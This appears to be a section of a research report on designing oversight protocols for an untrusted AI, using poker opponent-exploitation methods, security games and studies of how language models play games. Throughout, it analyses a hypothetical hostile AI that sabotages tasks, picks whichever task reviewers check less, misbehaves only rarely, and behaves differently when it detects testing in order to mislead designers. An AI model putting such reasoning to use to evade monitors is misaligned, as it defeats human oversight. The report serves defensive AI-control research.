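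Whether three is a reasonable limit depends on whether tasks fail independently. If each of the ten tasks fails independently with probability 5%, the chance that more than three fail is only about 0.1%. If instead there is a 5% chance that the AI is hostile and would sabotage all ten, each task still has a 5% chance of failing, but there is also a 5% chance that they all fail, for a loss of 55. The 0.6% figure in Bertsimas and Sim's problem also depends on errors being independent.

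A low Γ is therefore a good assumption about accidents, but for a hostile AI the designer needs evidence that something limits the number of successful attacks. Using ten copies of the same model doesn't limit it, because if one copy is hostile, the others probably are too. Using separately developed models might limit it, if they don't cooperate or share the same faults. Handing out the work in batches of three might also limit it, if the reviewers can reliably find any sabotage in one batch before the AI starts the next.

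## Exploitability and limited reliance on a model of the AI

Capping the number of failures protects a designer who has no idea what the AI will do. But designers often have a prediction, based on tests or past incidents, that they only partly trust. In the two-task example, a designer who fully trusts the prediction that the AI will sabotage task B never checks task A, and loses 10 if the AI sabotages A instead. A designer who ignores the prediction checks A with probability 5/7 and loses 2.86 on average, whichever task the AI sabotages. People who write poker programs face the same choice with every opponent, and they have found several ways to limit how much they rely on a prediction.

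### How much a strategy can lose

The exploitability of a strategy is the difference between the payoff the player could have guaranteed and the payoff that the strategy guarantees:

ex(x) = v − min over y of U(x, y), where v = max over z of [ min over y of U(z, y) ]

A maximin strategy guarantees v, so its exploitability is zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the player also gets v in every Nash equilibrium, and an opponent who knows x will inflict the full loss by pursuing its own interests. If the AI's goals differ from the designer's but are not directly opposed to them, the formula still measures how much the designer could lose, but the AI may have no reason to cause that loss. In the two-task example, v is −2.86, so the exploitability is 5.04 at x = 0.21 and 7.14 at x = 0.

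A strategy with zero exploitability may win very little. In McCracken and Bowling's rerun of a rock-paper-scissors contest between 25 programs (*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, 2004), the program that chose at random, and so had zero exploitability, finished 20th.

### Setting a limit on the loss

In McCracken and Bowling's solution, the player first decides how much to risk. A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, and the player picks the ε-safe strategy that does best against the model. Any kind of model can be used, because the limit on exploitability holds even if the model is wrong.

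Suppose the designer predicts that the AI will sabotage B. Checking A less often then helps, but it raises the loss if the AI sabotages A. That loss is 10(1 − x), so keeping it to at most 2.86 + ε requires x to be at least 5/7 − ε/10. The designer picks the lowest x allowed.

| Limit ε | Probability of checking A | Loss if the AI sabotages B, as predicted | Loss if it sabotages A |
|---|---|---|---|
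| 0 | 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 61% | 2.46 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.66 | 5.86 |
| 7.14 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

Each extra unit of possible loss the designer accepts lowers the predicted loss by 0.4. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the designer trusts the prediction. But the designer can set the limit on possible loss without deciding that, based on how large a loss the company can tolerate.

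In a repeated game, the limit can change with experience. McCracken and Bowling update it after each round t:

ε(t + 1) = ε(t) + f(t + 1) + U(x(t), y(t)) − v

The limit grows when the player does better than v and shrinks when the player does worse. The term f is a small allowance that keeps the limit above zero. The largest possible loss in a round uses up the whole limit and leaves only the new allowance for the next round. The player's total shortfall below v can therefore never exceed the sum of the allowances. McCracken and Bowling set f(t) to β/t, where β is the gap between v and the worst payoff in the game. Over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, these allowances add up to only about 7.5 points.

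McCracken and Bowling added this rule to each of the 24 programs in the contest that tried to predict their opponents. It significantly raised the scores of 15 and significantly lowered none. The weakest program went from −19,674 points to 101, while the strongest went from 4,123 to 4,116. They compare the rule to insurance, since a good predictor loses a little by using it and a bad one avoids heavy losses.

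The insurance is less suitable for a designer who could suffer an irreversible loss. The first allowance, f(1), equals β, so the rule permits any strategy in the first round. The designer in the two-task example could begin by never checking A and lose 10 at once. A smaller first allowance would fix this. The proof permits one because it requires only that the allowances are positive and their average tends to zero.

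A stricter rule, from Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, lets the player risk only the gifts already received, meaning what the opponent's mistakes have given away. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that gifts are possible only if the opponent can do something that isn't a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The two-task example allows no gifts, since at x = 5/7 the designer loses 2.86 whichever task the AI sabotages. But suppose there is also a task C, on which the designer loses only 1 from unreviewed sabotage. The maximin protocol still divides its checks between A and B, so if the AI sabotages C, the designer loses 1 instead of 2.86. In the next round, the designer can risk the 1.86 difference by checking A only 53% of the time. Even if the AI then sabotages A, the two losses add up to 5.71, the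 same as two rounds of the maximin loss.

These rules require the player to know v, which may be impossible to calculate for a complicated game. Jeary and Turrini instead start from whatever strategy the player already has and guarantee no less than its worst-case payoff. A designer could likewise start from the protocol now in use. The guarantee would then be only as good as that protocol's worst case, but *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the strategies people can compute for complex games are often exploitable anyway.

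### Following the model with probability p

Finding the best ε-safe strategy is too slow in a large game such as poker. In 2007 Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a method that is easier to compute, the restricted Nash response. The player imagines that the opponent will follow the model m with probability p and will otherwise play freely. In a zero-sum game, the player solves:

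max over x of [ p × U(x, m) + (1 − p) × min over y of U(x, y) ]

The formula is maximin at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. It is the same as Ellsberg's 1961 rule for a decision-maker who cannot rule out any distribution, with p in place of the confidence ρ.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes the calculation as a game containing two copies of the original game. The player is assigned to one copy at random and doesn't know which. In one, the opponent's moves come from the model, and in the other a free opponent chooses them. The free opponent knows that the player is partly relying on the model and exploits this, so the player can't just prepare for a mixture of the model and ordinary equilibrium play. Because the free opponent does as much harm as possible, the player doesn't need to know what the real opponent wants, which helps a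 designer who is unsure of an AI's goals.

Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response with p above 0 is also the best ε-safe strategy for some ε, namely its own exploitability. Since the worst payoff from x is v − ex(x), the player is maximising

p × U(x, m) + (1 − p) × (v − ex(x))

No other strategy can do better against the model without being more exploitable. If one did, its first term would be higher and its second at least as high, so the player would have chosen it.

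A small change in p can change the strategy completely, though, as the two-task example shows. If the model predicts that the AI will sabotage B, the expected loss for x up to 5/7 is

4px + 10(1 − p)(1 − x)

Raising x changes this loss at the rate 14p − 10. If p is below 5/7, the loss falls as x rises, so the designer raises x to 5/7, beyond which sabotage of B becomes the worst case. If p is above 5/7, the loss grows with x, so the designer sets x to 0. A designer who gives the model a 71% chance of being right therefore checks A 71% of the time, while one who gives it a 72% chance never checks A. Intermediate values of x, such as the 61% that goes with a loss limit of 1, are optimal only when p is exactly 5/7, in which case every x from 0 to 5/7 is equally good.

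Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, found the same contrast in a game that is not zero-sum. As the weight on the prediction rose, the player's strategy either stayed the same or jumped, whereas it varied smoothly with the loss limit. This is a strong reason for a designer to set a loss limit instead of a weight, because few people could defend choosing a weight of 71% over 72%, yet that choice determines whether anyone ever checks the payment system.

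Damer and Gini's own method assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability p and otherwise gives its best response to the player's strategy, as in a leader-follower game. It also limits the player's loss to a worst-case opponent. In the two-task example without a limit, the designer would set x just above 0.2, where an AI that pursues its own gains prefers B, and would lower x to 0 only if p were above 0.92. With a loss limit of 1, the designer would check A 61% of the time for any value of p. The limit protects the designer from an AI whose goals differ from those assumed, but leaves the designer about 1.66 worse off if the assumption was right.

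In 100-round games with conflicting but not opposed interests, Damer and Gini's combined method did well against best-responding opponents after 10 to 20 rounds of learning. Against these opponents, a player that used only McCracken and Bowling's limit earned no more than the guaranteed value. Against opponents that did as much harm as possible, the limit was the important factor, and players that used it soon settled on maximin.

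Damer and Gini also identify a case in which a loss limit doesn't help. Suppose the AI could wipe the company's servers, causing a loss of 50, whichever task the reviewer checks. Every x then has the same worst case and therefore an exploitability of zero, so any limit permits all of them. The designer would follow the prediction completely and never check A. A restricted Nash response would do the same for any p above 0. The designer therefore has to deal with the servers separately, perhaps by removing the AI's access to them, before a limit can protect the two tasks.

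### The 2007 poker experiments

Johanson and colleagues tested their method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They measured results in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller fixed bet. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand.

The researchers first built a model of each of seven poker programs. Typically they watched a program play five million hands against a simple opponent that called and raised at random, and counted how often the program took each action in each kind of situation. They then computed a best response to these frequencies in a simplified version of the game. One of the programs, A60, was an earlier, failed attempt to build an exploitative player. The table compares three strategies, each of which played against the seven programs and a near-equilibrium player.

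| Strategy | Result against A60 | Worst result | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 0 (against itself) | 56 |

The best response to A60 won 2,170 millibets a hand against it but lost to every other opponent. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though A60 was so weak that it would have done better against a skilled opponent by always folding. The near-equilibrium player didn't lose to any opponent, but it won only 93 millibets a hand against A60.

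Johanson and colleagues chose p to keep the restricted Nash response's exploitability near 100 millibets a hand. Against A60, this strategy won about a quarter as much as the best response and more than six times as much as the near-equilibrium player. They found that reducing p slightly from 1 usually made a strategy far less exploitable while giving up only a little of its gain against the model. This isn't possible in the two-task example, which has only one decision and a constant trade-off between the two kinds of loss. A poker strategy covers a huge number of decisions, so the player can start by relying less on the model where that reliance is riskiest.

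They also let a program switch between four of these responses during a match. Against two competition programs that nobody had modelled, switching between restricted Nash responses won more than near-equilibrium play, while switching between best responses did badly. Some weaknesses are evidently common enough to exploit in an unfamiliar opponent. Whether AIs from different developers share such weaknesses is a separate empirical question.

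### Models built from too little evidence

A restricted Nash response is the best possible one for its level of exploitability only if the model is accurate. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows that it can do badly otherwise. Johanson and Bowling modelled an aggressive poker program from observed games. As they raised p, the assumed probability that the opponent follows the model, the responses kept improving against the model but eventually got worse against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. A million games that the program had played against itself were useless, because they contained no evidence about situations it avoided, and the model had to guess what it would do there. A designer who has watched an AI only on low-stakes tasks similarly lacks evidence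 about what it would do when the stakes are high.

Johanson and Bowling fix this by giving each decision its own p. One version sets p to n/(s + n), where n is the number of times the opponent has been seen making that decision and s is a constant. With no observations, p is 0, and the player prepares for the worst at that decision instead of guessing what the opponent will do.

They proved that this version is a form of maxmin expected utility. The set of priors contains every prior that carries no more weight than s real observations. The worst of these puts all its weight on the most harmful action. After n observations, the player's estimate gives a weight of n/(s + n) to the observed frequencies and the remaining s/(s + n) to the most harmful action.

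In the two-task example, suppose the designer has seen the AI sabotage task B n times and never sabotage task A. The weight passes 5/7 when n is greater than 2.5s. With s = 10, the designer checks A 71% of the time until the 26th observation, then stops checking A. This assumes that the AI chooses by a fixed habit, which an AI trying to mislead the designer wouldn't do.

Even many observations can mislead the designer if they cover only some of what happens. Suppose the AI sabotages task A with probability 2/7 and task B otherwise, and the reviewer checks A with probability 5/7 and B otherwise. If nobody discovers unreviewed sabotage, half of the recorded cases will be on A, because the reviewer checks A more often. More reviews would make the designer more confident in the wrong figure. Here the designer can correct the figure by dividing the number of cases on each task by how often the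 reviewer checked that task.

Poker players can't correct their records so easily, because an opponent who folds never shows their cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) proves that estimates based only on revealed hands can converge to the wrong answer. The solution is to play some hands in ways that lead the opponent to reveal more, while staying within a loss limit. The limit holds whatever the player learns, but a tight limit slows learning. For situations that the player's usual strategy never reaches, halving a small limit doubles the number of hands needed. After a million hands against an opponent that folded too often in the last round, the player could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips a hand with ordinary observation, and 0.692 when some of those hands were used to probe.

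### Checking the strategy before using it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines a cautious model with a direct check on exploitability. Its main test is Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck.

The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 groups of similar situations. For each frequency, it calculates a confidence interval that remains valid however often the program checks the data. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Under the statistical assumptions, the chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5%.

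The program then builds a model that understates the opponent's weakness. If an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time and the interval for the opponent runs from 40% to 60%, the model uses 40%. Where the program has not confirmed a weakness, the model uses equilibrium play.

Next, the program computes restricted responses to this model at several values of p. Before using one, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that exact strategy. It plays the strategy only if this amount, called the certificate, is within a budget. Otherwise it tries a lower p, and at p = 0 it returns to equilibrium play.

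Li and Huang compared this method with several others against 24 scripted opponents, in 800-hand matches with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Half of the opponents made one or two blatant errors, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout.

| Method | Average gain per hand late in the match | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | about 0 |
| Wait for a proven profit, then give a full best response | 0.034 | not certified |
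| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands, equilibrium play in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Mixing in a full best response gained slightly more than Li and Huang's method, but the mixture's exploitability was nearly 14 times the budget. A best response to a near-equilibrium model tends to be extreme. Playing it half the time exposes the player to about half its exploitability, whereas a restricted response hedges within each hand.

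The fixed restricted response did almost as well as Li and Huang's method and also stayed within the budget, so the gains alone are weak evidence that their method's added complexity is worthwhile. But nothing in the fixed response enforced the budget, and in a smaller test with p fixed at 0.7, exploitability rose to 0.248.

The program calculates the certificate without using the model. It searches the whole game for the opponent that would do best against the strategy it is about to play, including opponents that know that strategy. If the model is wrong, the program may choose an unprofitable strategy, but its expected loss is still no more than the certificate. A designer can do the same in the two-task example. Checking A 61% of the time loses at most 3.86 whichever task the AI sabotages, and the designer can calculate this without testing the AI.

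Li and Huang also tried opponents designed to defeat the method. One displayed a weakness until the program began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. Against this opponent, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while a version without a budget lost 1.25. They also checked 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents across three small games and found no loss that exceeded the certificate by more than a small numerical tolerance.

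The method is safe partly because it is slow to act. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 observations to confirm that a frequency has shifted from 10% to 28%, far more than one group of situations provides in 800 hands. In a test with different statistical settings, the program confirmed weaknesses in only one of the 12 subtly flawed opponents after 800 hands, and in seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made errors worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter, but in situations so rare that the program gained nothing. If an AI misbehaves only rarely, a designer who used this method would probably keep the maximin protocol for a long time.

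The exact check also requires a game small enough to search completely. Leduc hold'em has 288 decision situations, while the two-player limit Texas Hold'em of the 2007 experiments has about 10^18 game states. Milec and colleagues handle larger games by searching a few steps ahead and representing the rest of the game with a small set of strategies, but their method doesn't provide the same certificate.

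Li and Huang's games are zero-sum, so the opponent that wins the most also does the most harm. For an AI with other goals, a designer would have to calculate the certificate from their own losses. The certificate would still be valid, but it could rule out good protocols. With a budget of 1, the designer in the two-task example couldn't use x = 0.21, even if the AI's goals meant it would certainly sabotage B.

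The rules of poker specify everything an opponent can do, but a designer has to list what an AI can do. The figure of 3.86 assumes that the AI will sabotage one task. If it sabotaged both, the designer would lose 6.31 on average.

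## What experiments show about optimal and predicted opponents

Poker has fixed rules, and everybody knows what the players want. Planning security patrols is harder because human attackers value things differently and make mistakes. Since about 2010, researchers in this field have disagreed about whether defenders should try to predict those mistakes or just limit the damage the mistakes can do.

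Both sides were reacting to the leader-follower solution that airports and air marshals were already using. It assumes that the attacker sees the defender's probabilities, plays an exact best response, and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

### COBRA's tolerance for near-optimal attacks

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), Pita, Jain and colleagues proposed a method called COBRA. The defender chooses a tolerance ε and prepares for the most harmful attack whose payoff to the attacker is within ε of the best one. Gan and colleagues later used the same idea with their δ, so a tolerance of 1 again means checking task A 30% of the time in the two-task example. In a zero-sum game, the tolerance changes nothing because any attack that is worse for the attacker is better for the defender.

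COBRA also allows for attackers who misjudge the odds. People who have seen little of a patrol tend to assume that every option is equally likely, so COBRA uses the formula

believed probability = α × equal share + (1 − α) × true probability

Here α is 1 for an attacker that has seen nothing and 0 for one that knows the odds. In the two-task example, an attacker with α = 0.5 would believe that the reviewer checks A at least 25% of the time, whatever the true rate. It would therefore always prefer B, and the designer could stop checking A altogether. But if the AI knew the odds, it would sabotage A and the designer would lose 10.

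Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on engineering students in a game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors at random with fixed odds, and each student chose one door to rob. The screen showed both sides' payoffs for each door, and students earned 15 cents per point. Some students saw the exact odds, while others saw where the pirates had stood in 20 or five earlier rounds, or saw no earlier rounds. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games.

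In one set of payoffs, the leader-follower solution predicted an average of 0.39 points for the pirates, but they actually averaged −2.19. Only 12.5% of the students who knew the odds chose a door that was at least as good for the pirates as predicted. Maximin would have guaranteed −1.63, so in this case the pirates would have done better to plan for the worst case than to assume a perfect opponent. A version of COBRA with ε = 2.5 and α = 0.37 averaged −0.33.

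In another set of payoffs, where students' mistakes hurt the pirates less, the leader-follower solution did significantly better than every other method, including COBRA, when students knew the odds. Pita and colleagues then found a value of α with which COBRA did slightly better, but they looked for it only after their first choices had failed.

### Quantal response

In COBRA, the designer's loss can rise sharply if the AI is willing to give up slightly more than the tolerance ε. In the two-task example with ε = 1, the designer expects to lose 1.2, but would lose 7 if an AI willing to give up slightly more than 1 sabotaged A instead.

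The quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought to game theory in 1995, has no such edge. It gives every action some probability, and a lower one the more the mistake would cost the attacker:

P(y) = exp(λ × V(x, y)) / sum over all actions z of exp(λ × V(x, z))

As before, V(x, y) is the AI's payoff from action y under protocol x. The attacker chooses at random when the rationality parameter λ is 0, and its behaviour approaches a best response as λ grows.

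In the two-task example, the AI sabotages A with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ(10x − 2))). Suppose λ = 1 and the designer has set x = 0.21, expecting a perfect best response. The AI gains only 0.10 more from B than from A, so it sabotages A about 47% of the time, and the designer loses 4.19 on average instead of 0.84. With the best protocol against this AI, the designer checks A about 44% of the time and loses 2.08 on average.

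Ties between tasks can also greatly affect the loss in this model. At x = 0.2 the two tasks are equally attractive, and a quantal attacker chooses each half the time, however high λ is. The leader-follower solution puts the loss at 0.8, but the average loss against this attacker is 4.4. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in games about where to put decoys in a computer network, where ties are common because many machines are interchangeable. The leader-follower solution overstated the defender's payoff by about half a point in one of these games and by about 17 points in another.

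Rahman and colleagues then simulated attackers whose rationality the defender had misjudged. A protocol designed for a noisy attacker beat the leader-follower protocol in all 144 scenarios, by 46% to 175%. These results show how much worse a defender would do by ignoring noise, but since every attacker was simulated, they aren't evidence that real attackers are noisy.

In one of the games, a moderately irrational attacker did the most damage. The same is true in the two-task example, even if the designer knows λ and chooses the best protocol for it. The designer loses 2 if λ is 0, because a random AI doesn't move to B when the reviewer always checks A. Against a perfectly rational AI, the designer loses only about 0.8, because the designer can steer it away from A. At λ = 0.2, the AI is hard to steer but still tends to choose the task the reviewer checks less, and the designer loses 2.85,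 almost as much as under maximin.

λ is an unreliable measure of how clever an attacker is. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that it depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff halves the λ that fits the same behaviour, so an estimate from one game means little in another with different stakes.

### MATCH

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposed MATCH, a method that limits the defender's losses from the attacker's mistakes without predicting those mistakes. The defender chooses a number β. If the attacker does something other than its best response, the defender's extra loss must be no more than β times what the attacker gives up by doing so.

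In the two-task example, the AI prefers B whenever x is above 0.2. If it sabotages A instead, it gives up 8x − 2(1 − x), or 10x − 2. The designer loses 10(1 − x) instead of 4x, which is 10 − 14x more. MATCH therefore requires

10 − 14x ≤ β(10x − 2)

The designer wants x to be as low as this allows, because the expected loss from B is 4x. So

x = (10 + 2β)/(14 + 10β)

When β = 0, x is 5/7, which is the maximin protocol. When β = 1, x is 0.5, and an AI that switched to A would give up 3 to make the designer lose 3 more. As β becomes very large, x approaches 0.2, which is the leader-follower solution.

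| Protocol | Probability of checking A | Loss if the AI sabotages B | Loss if it sabotages A | Average loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | 21% | 0.84 | 7.90 | 4.19 |
| COBRA with ε = 1 | 30% | 1.20 | 7.00 | 2.76 |
| Best for λ = 1 | 44% | 1.76 | 5.60 | 2.08 |
| MATCH with β = 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.14 |
| Maximin | 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The leader-follower protocol does worse than maximin against the noisy AI, as it did against the students. MATCH does nearly as well as the protocol designed for λ = 1, and it doesn't require the designer to estimate λ.

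MATCH allows a large loss if the AI would have to give up a lot to cause it, whereas the ε-safe strategies that McCracken and Bowling use for repeated games cap the loss from every action equally. MATCH's limit is reasonable for an AI with goals of its own, but an AI that wanted only to do harm wouldn't care what it gave up.

### The tests of 2012 and 2013

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR, a method that gives the best response to a quantal attacker and had beaten its earlier rivals. They recruited 363 people online, who played 8,823 games across 104 sets of payoffs. Each game had eight targets and three guards, and the players saw the odds and both sides' payoffs. MATCH used β = 1 throughout, and BRQR used a λ of about 0.75, taken from earlier experiments.

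MATCH did significantly better in 44 of the 104 settings and significantly worse in six, which is a clear result in its favor. Pita and colleagues also count the 54 settings with no significant difference as ones where MATCH did at least as well, for a total of 98. That count is generous, because only 25 to 42 people played in each setting and a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

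BRQR lost largely because its predictions were wrong. In 83 of the 100 new settings, a statistical test rejected its forecast of how often people would attack each target. Even in the 17 where the forecast passed, BRQR won only three times. Pita and colleagues then re-estimated BRQR's λ for each of 15 settings, getting values from 0.01 to 1.39, and tested it on 41 more people. MATCH still won eight times and never lost, although it had already won once in all 15 settings.

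Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied in 2013 with a better model. They kept the quantal formula but replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a simple sum:

−9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

A rational attacker would multiply the payoffs by the probabilities, whereas the attacker in this model adds the payoffs and the chance of a guard together, each with its own weight. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters it as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the three weights from just 33 people who had played ten games each. The resulting forecasts passed the statistical test in 51% of 100 settings, compared with 8% for the original quantal model.

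In several tests of SU-BRQR, the method that responds to this model, 547 people played 11,102 games in all. The table counts statistically significant wins.

| Test | Behaviour model wins | No significant difference | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quantal model, 104 settings (2012) | 6 | 54 | 44 |
| SU-BRQR, online players, 22 settings | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, against an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
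| SU-BRQR, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SU-BRQR, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved MATCH used the same sum to describe what attackers want, and a β that Nguyen and colleagues had tuned using their model. With these changes, it performed nearly as well as their model. Much of the gain in 2013 therefore came from a better understanding of what attackers care about, which a defender can use with either approach.

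The experts were current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and 27 of them played in each setting. Nguyen and colleagues used them as stand-ins for real attackers and kept the weights they had estimated from online players. The experts were somewhat more rational, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the online players. Both groups played the same games, so differences in payoff units don't affect this comparison. The experts were still far from perfectly rational, and SU-BRQR beat the leader-follower solution against them in all 22 settings, significantly in 19.

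The model's lead over MATCH shrank when the attackers were experts and when there were 24 targets instead of eight. In the larger games, the lead recovered after Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the model's weights from 388 new choices. A behaviour model therefore seems worth using if the defender has data from similar attackers in a similar situation. Without such data, the defender loses little by using MATCH.

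### Poachers in Uganda

Attackers in laboratory experiments lose at most a few dollars. In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues tested the same models on rangers' records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They divided the park into 2,423 one-kilometre squares and used 2,352 poaching attacks from 2012. They fitted the models to 80% of the attacks and used them to predict where the rest took place.

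The researchers scored each model by how often it rated a square with an attack as riskier than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The original quantal model and the 2013 model both scored 0.67. Adding the distance a poacher would have to travel raised the 2013 model's score to 0.73. A model of a perfectly rational poacher did extremely badly, and models with a COBRA-style tolerance did worse than the quantal ones whatever the tolerance. But rangers can record only the attacks they find, so the models may partly have learned where rangers go.

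Rangers also don't know exactly how many animals live in each square, so they don't know exactly how much harm an attack there would do. The same paper introduces a method called ARROW, which uses the behaviour model to predict poachers and minimax regret to handle the unknown payoffs. In one small example, there are two targets and one guard, and each payoff is known only to lie within a range. ARROW's solution is to guard the first target 35% of the time. Under the payoffs that maximize the regret of this choice, the defender gets −0.14, but would have got 2.06 by guarding that target 48% of the time. The regret is the difference, 2.20, and any other choice has a larger maximum regret.

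In ten random samples of 50 squares, ARROW's patrols had much less maximum regret than the rangers' past patrols. This result was calculated within the model, and nobody had yet measured whether more animals survived. Splitting the problem this way is still useful for a designer, who could use a prediction for the part with data and a cautious rule for the part without. For parks with too few records to learn how poachers behave, the paper has a second version that assumes a perfectly rational attacker and applies minimax regret to the payoffs alone.

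### When the opponent adapts

In Moisan and Gonzalez's *Security under Uncertainty* (2017), 927 people each played 100 rounds of a zero-sum game as the defender against a computer attacker, starting with 200 points. Against an attacker that used a minimax strategy, the average final score was 67 points, which is what that strategy yields whatever the defender does. Against a random attacker, the average was 156 out of a possible 250.

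A third attacker kept track of the defender's past choices and responded to the most likely next one. This made it predictable, and a defender who worked out the rule could have finished with 395.5 points. People averaged 132, so an adaptive opponent can have a large weakness that defenders fail to exploit. The average was 163 when people knew all the payoffs and 107 when they didn't know how often an attack would succeed despite their defences.

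### How well language models respond

None of these attackers was an AI that made its own choices. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest measurements of how language models play. Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a program that creates new two-player betting games, so models can't have memorised the solutions. In one experiment, five models were given a full description of the fixed program they were playing against, and three of them also played without the description. For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the exact best response and scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

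| Model | Opponent's strategy disclosed | Opponent's strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 are due to sampling error. When the stronger models could read a strategy, as the follower can in a leader-follower game, they gave essentially perfect best responses to it. The oldest and weakest model did no better when it could read the strategy than when it couldn't.

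Models also played 27 games against an exact equilibrium strategy. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the models in the table, could not have chosen better in 99.1% of the decisions that Shadarevian and colleagues scored.

Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because even a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses Scissors breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the models rarely randomise and that the strongest almost always give the same answer in the same situation. They estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal by exploiting this in the top models, though the estimate assumes that each model otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy.

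Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested randomising directly in six smaller current models. In the game, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. The matching player's equilibrium odds depend only on the opponent's prizes, so they stay at 50% for each option even if one of the matching player's own prizes becomes much larger. When Foster made the prize for matching on "Top" eight times the base prize, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People had chosen it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment.

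Foster read 68 samples of the models' reasoning. In at least 48, including every sample from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium odds but then argued for a single choice instead of randomizing. Access to a random-number tool helped the models that used it. When the models had the tool, an opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six, but no detectable amount more against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

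If an AI in the two-task example can't observe the odds, in equilibrium it would sabotage A with probability 2/7, which depends on the designer's losses. An AI that behaved like Foster's models would probably look at its own gains and sabotage B nearly every time. The designer could then check B every time and lose nothing. But the prediction could fail as soon as the AI got a new tool, since a random-number generator changed how Claude Haiku 5.5 played.

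There is less agreement about which formula describes these models best. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 decisions from six versions of GPT-5. When AIs played each other, a new version of the quantal response model that allows the players' choices to be correlated fitted better overall than the usual model. The new version has a separate adjustable number for each action, so some of its better fit is expected. The usual model fitted better in the human-AI games they constructed. Results also become outdated quickly. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that reasoning models could solve clear-cut games but struggled when they had to infer what the other player was thinking.

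### From human attackers to an untrusted AI

The human experiments support behaviour models only where there are many attackers and a record of what they did. Poachers leave snares as evidence, and online players had no reason to hide how they choose. An untrusted AI may have such a reason, and AI models can often detect when someone is testing them. If an AI chose at random in every test, the designer would estimate λ as 0, always check A, and expect to lose 2. If the AI then pursued its own gains, it would sabotage B every time, and the designer would lose 4.

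However, a designer can run one AI thousands of times and so collect far more data on it than anyone has on a single poacher. Foster suggests that what an opponent learns from one copy of a model may help against other copies. A designer's prediction would likewise be right or wrong for every copy, whereas errors in predicting several hundred separate people partly cancel out.

The case for expecting blunders is also weaker for AI than for people. Intelligence experts fell well short of a best response to odds they could see, while GPT-5.4 played as close to a best response as Shadarevian and colleagues could measure. Those were small games with clear rules, and the models were trying to win chips because they had been instructed to. The scores are therefore some evidence of how well a capable AI could pursue a goal, but not of which goal an untrusted AI has.

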